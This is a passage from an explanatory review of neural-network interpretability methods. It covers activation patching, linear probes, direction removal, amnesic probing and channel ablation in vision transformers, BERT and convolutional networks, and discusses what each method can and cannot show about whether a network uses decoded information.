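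For patching, they used pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and a copy without B. They swapped tokens at each layer and measured the difference between the model's scores for "two" and "one". They also trained linear probes at each layer to predict the total count from a single object token, background token or classification token.

| Layers | Probe on an object token | Effect of swapping object tokens | Probe on the classification token | Effect of swapping the classification token |
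|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | low accuracy | adding or hiding an object changes the count | low accuracy | none |
| Middle | accuracy rising | swapping an object present in both images can change the count | above 90% | none |
| Final | above 90% | none | high accuracy | changes the count |

The middle-layer result for object tokens is the most surprising. Object A is in both images, so replacing its token with the one from the other image doesn't add or remove an object. Yet moving A's token from the two-object run to the one-object run changed the prediction from one to two, and moving it the other way changed the prediction from two to one. A's token must have carried some information about the rest of the image.

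This information was imprecise. In one pair, the source image had three objects and the target had only the rectangle. Swapping in the rectangle's tokens from the source raised the prediction from one to two at the eighth and ninth blocks, but never to three. With four objects in the source, the same kind of swap raised the prediction only to two and had no effect in the last three blocks.

Object tokens lost their influence a few blocks before the end, when later attention steps could still have used them. This finding is more informative than the results at the last block, which follow from the architecture if the classifier receives only the classification token.

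Swapping middle-layer object tokens can also change the network's prediction even though the probe decodes the count poorly from them. The probe had to choose the exact count from ten possible answers using one token. A swap replaces all 768 numbers in the token, and later layers can combine them with information from other tokens. A signal that another object is present could be enough to change a prediction from one to two.

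Huang and Chang tested one copy of one model on 20 image pairs. The objects were aligned exactly with the patches, unlike the objects in photographs. The results are good evidence that the layers where a probe can decode information can differ from the layers where the network uses it, but not that this difference occurs at the same depths in other transformers.

### Shuffled classification tokens in five pre-trained models

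A January 2026 post, *Lab Note*, reports a similar result for photographs. It covers five pre-trained models: an ordinary vision transformer, DeiT (which learned partly from a convolutional network's outputs), BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP. At each layer, the researcher trained a linear probe on the classification token to predict the ImageNet class. In a separate test, the researcher shuffled the classification tokens in batches of 128 and measured the final output's accuracy.

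The probes improved gradually with depth in all five models, in line with the general rise in classification-token accuracy. Shuffling had no clear effect on the output until the last layers.

The models differed in how they produced the final classification, which affects what the test can show. The DINOv2 classifier used both the classification token and the patch average, and DeiT averaged in predictions from a second special token, so the researcher repeated the tests on these two models with the additional inputs turned off. Shuffling at the last layer then reduced accuracy to chance, which confirmed that the method worked. The CLIP classifier used only the patch average, and shuffling never had much effect on it. That result reflects the classifier attached to CLIP more than CLIP itself, since a probe on CLIP's final classification token was more accurate than this classifier.

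### Reading middle layers with the final classifier

A new probe at each layer can use directions that the network's own classifier does not. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, instead applied the final classifier's weight matrix W to tokens from earlier blocks, without training anything. They measured the result by the rank of the correct class:

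identifiability = 1 − rank / number of classes

The rank starts at 0 for the highest score, so a value of 1 means the correct class came first. Mean identifiability rose over the blocks in all seven vision transformers tested, for both classification and patch tokens.

The residual stream helps explain what this method measures. Let h be the classification token after some block, and u₁, u₂, … the updates that the later steps add. If we ignore the final normalisation, the network's class scores are

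W(h + u₁ + u₂ + …) + b = Wh + Wu₁ + Wu₂ + … + b

Wh is therefore the part of the final scores that h already contributes, excluding anything later blocks will compute from h. Training a new probe on h tests whether the class is linearly decodable in any direction, while applying the final classifier to h tests whether the class is already in the directions that determine the output.

*Lab Note* reports that new probes do much better than the final classifier in the intermediate layers of ViT-B/16. At layer 5, the final classifier's accuracy on the classification token was only about 10%, but identifiability was about 95%, which means the correct class had an average rank of around 50 out of 1,000. Identifiability can therefore be high in layers where the final classifier rarely ranks the correct class first.

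Vilas and colleagues also tested which patch tokens mattered for the prediction. They removed tokens from images in order of estimated importance and measured how the accuracy of a ViT-B/32 changed. The scores from new linear probes did not significantly predict which tokens mattered, although the probes often decoded the class better than the final classifier did. A ranking based on the final classifier worked well, but it also used gradients to estimate how more attention to each token would change the classification token. The probe scores contained no information about attention, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the ranking's advantage came from the final classifier and how much from the gradients.

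Neither method proves that the network uses the information. The final classifier can identify the class from many of the patch tokens after the last block, even though those tokens have no effect on the output, and a token with a low score may hold information that later blocks will use. Applying the final classifier to earlier layers is also harder in a ResNet-50. The classifier takes 2,048 channels as input, so without an additional learned map it fits only the last of the four stages.

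### Why a null result does not prove that information is useless

The experiment in *Lab Note* supports the claim that the network can classify about equally well without the early content of its classification token, as long as the patch tokens are intact. It doesn't support the paper's stronger conclusion that the network never uses that content, because the patch tokens may hold the same information and later layers may copy it into the classification token again.

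There is good evidence that patch tokens can build up information about the class from each other, without the classification token. In the experiment by Ghiasi and colleagues, the last block alone could write most of the class information into a classification token that had carried no information about the image before that block. Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between the patch tokens and the classification token in a ViT-B/32, and the class remained just as identifiable in the final patch tokens. When they blocked attention among the patch tokens instead, the share of those tokens for which the correct class ranked first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%.

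An intervention can also have a real effect without changing accuracy. Suppose a middle-layer classification token gives the correct class a lead of 2 over another class, and later updates from the patches add 10 to that lead. If shuffling replaces the token with one that gives the other class a lead of 2, the correct class's final lead falls from 12 to 8, but the prediction stays the same. Measuring the loss or the score difference as well as accuracy would reveal this effect.

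Another test would stop the classification token from attending to the patches after a chosen block. The output would then depend only on what the token already contained. High accuracy would show that this content is sufficient for classification, even if shuffling had shown that it isn't necessary. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because blocking attention greatly disturbs the network.

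### Measuring the network's output after removing a direction

Measuring a probe's error after removing its own direction is not enough to show whether the network uses that direction. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained linear probes on a frozen ViT-B/16 to predict the distance to each patch of indoor photographs. At layer 8, the probe's average error was 0.875 metres. Removing the probe's direction raised the error to 1.60 metres, while removing random directions barely changed it.

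The formula already guarantees most of this. After the removal, the probe predicts its bias for every patch, so the new error depends only on how far the bias is from the true distances. Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show the network uses depth for classification.

In a second experiment on 20 image pairs, Sanghavi swapped only the component along the probe's direction and tracked the predictions of probes at later layers. A swap at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12. He concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. The effect could also shrink because the later probes use different directions, so they would detect only part of the swapped component even if it persisted unchanged.

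Even a change in the network's output can mislead if the removal was incomplete. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of a layer that stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first number, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still decode y perfectly. The network fails if its later layers use the first number and succeeds if they use the second, so neither outcome shows whether it needs y.

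Jiang found the same pattern in small sequence models. In a transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, removing one direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe still scored 100%. On another task, the removal had almost no effect on either the model or a new probe. Training a new probe after the removal takes little compute and would detect both cases.

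### Amnesic probing

To remove a property more completely, an experimenter can train a probe, remove the directions it uses, train another on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this procedure to BERT and measured how well the model could still predict words. For comparison, it also removed the same number of random directions. In another test, it gave the model back the correct labels for the removed property and fine-tuned the output layer. If this restored accuracy, losing the property was enough to explain the drop.

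The table gives their results for BERT's last layer when the words were visible in the input. Before any removal, the model predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
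| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing the information about them did not hurt performance. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt performance, though six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

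The result for grammatical relations is weak because the procedure removed almost the whole vector. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests. With the original procedure, removing random directions lowered word accuracy more than removing the targeted ones for grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean activation and the mean of all the others. Word accuracy fell to 79.5% for grammatical relations and 65.4% for detailed parts of speech, while removing random directions left it near 94%. BERT does seem to use both properties, but much of the original drop came from removing other information along with them.

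Class means can be a better guide than probe weights to which direction to remove from a layer. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, t + n and n, where t is the property and n is unrelated variation. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so w = (1, −1). Removing this direction changes both numbers to n + t/2, so half of the property remains and the second number now depends on it. A network that had used only the second number would change its output, although it had never used the property. The class means differ only in the first number, and removing that direction leaves (0, n), which does not contain t.

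*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on how completely they remove the target property and how little they change anything else. It treats the two as a trade-off, since an intervention that does nothing leaves everything else unchanged but also fails to remove the target.

After Jiang repeatedly removed the information that linear probes found, two pre-trained language models fine-tuned to track whether a count was odd or even lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy above chance. Random removals of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. The removal was incomplete in most runs, so the full effect could be larger. In one run, a smaller model still solved the task even though no linear probe could decode the answer after the removal. It may have used a nonlinear form of the information, which this method cannot remove.

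Some decodable information may have no separate direction to remove. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models that both interpret and generate images. Removing a direction linked to image generation reduced accuracy more on text-based spatial puzzles than on logic puzzles. Probes could also decode spatial information from the pathway for interpreting images, but removing directions from that pathway harmed performance in general. This result doesn't rule out that the models use the spatial information, which may be entangled with other information they use.

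### Tests on convolutional networks

Probe weights can also be misleading in convolutional networks. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared probe weights with differences between class means in three such networks. They used pairs of images with and without a feature, such as a timestamp, to find the direction in which the feature changed the activations. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, the difference between means was closer to this direction than the probe weights were, although the probe separated the images better.

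They also trained networks on synthetic birds in which only one part, such as the wing or beak, identified each class, so the networks had to use that part. To estimate the part's causal influence, they multiplied the gradient of the class score by the estimated direction for that part and counted how often the result was positive. When they used the difference between means as the direction, the test correctly showed the strongest possible influence in all three networks. Probe weights gave the same result in ResNet-18 but understated the influence in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. A gradient only predicts the effect of a small change, so this test is less direct than removing or swapping activations.

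For direct removal, it matters what replaces the original value. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes a method for making a network ignore an artefact in its training images. With v as the artefact's direction, scaled to length 1, the method computes

x′ = x − (v·x)v + (v·z)v

where z is the mean activation vector of images without the artefact. This gives every image a typical artefact-free value along v instead of zero. A mean isn't always the gentler choice, though. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting channels to their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero.

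Overall accuracy can also hide effects on particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one channel hardly changed a network's overall accuracy but significantly reduced its accuracy on some classes.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need channels that respond mainly to certain classes. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on such channels, which made them 2.5 times less selective without affecting accuracy. A network can therefore learn to classify without highly selective channels, but one trained without the penalty may still use them. A probe might still decode the class from combinations of less selective channels.

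A version of the counting experiment on a ResNet would give a different result at the last layer. If the experimenter replaces the vector at position i of the final feature map with the source image's, the class scores change by

(1/N) W(xᵢ,source − xᵢ,target)

where W is the classifier's weight matrix. Every position in the final map can therefore affect the output directly, whereas the final patch tokens of a transformer that classifies from its classification token cannot. In ResNet-50, each of the 49 positions contributes only one forty-ninth of the average, so swapping a single position may leave the prediction unchanged even though the network uses it.
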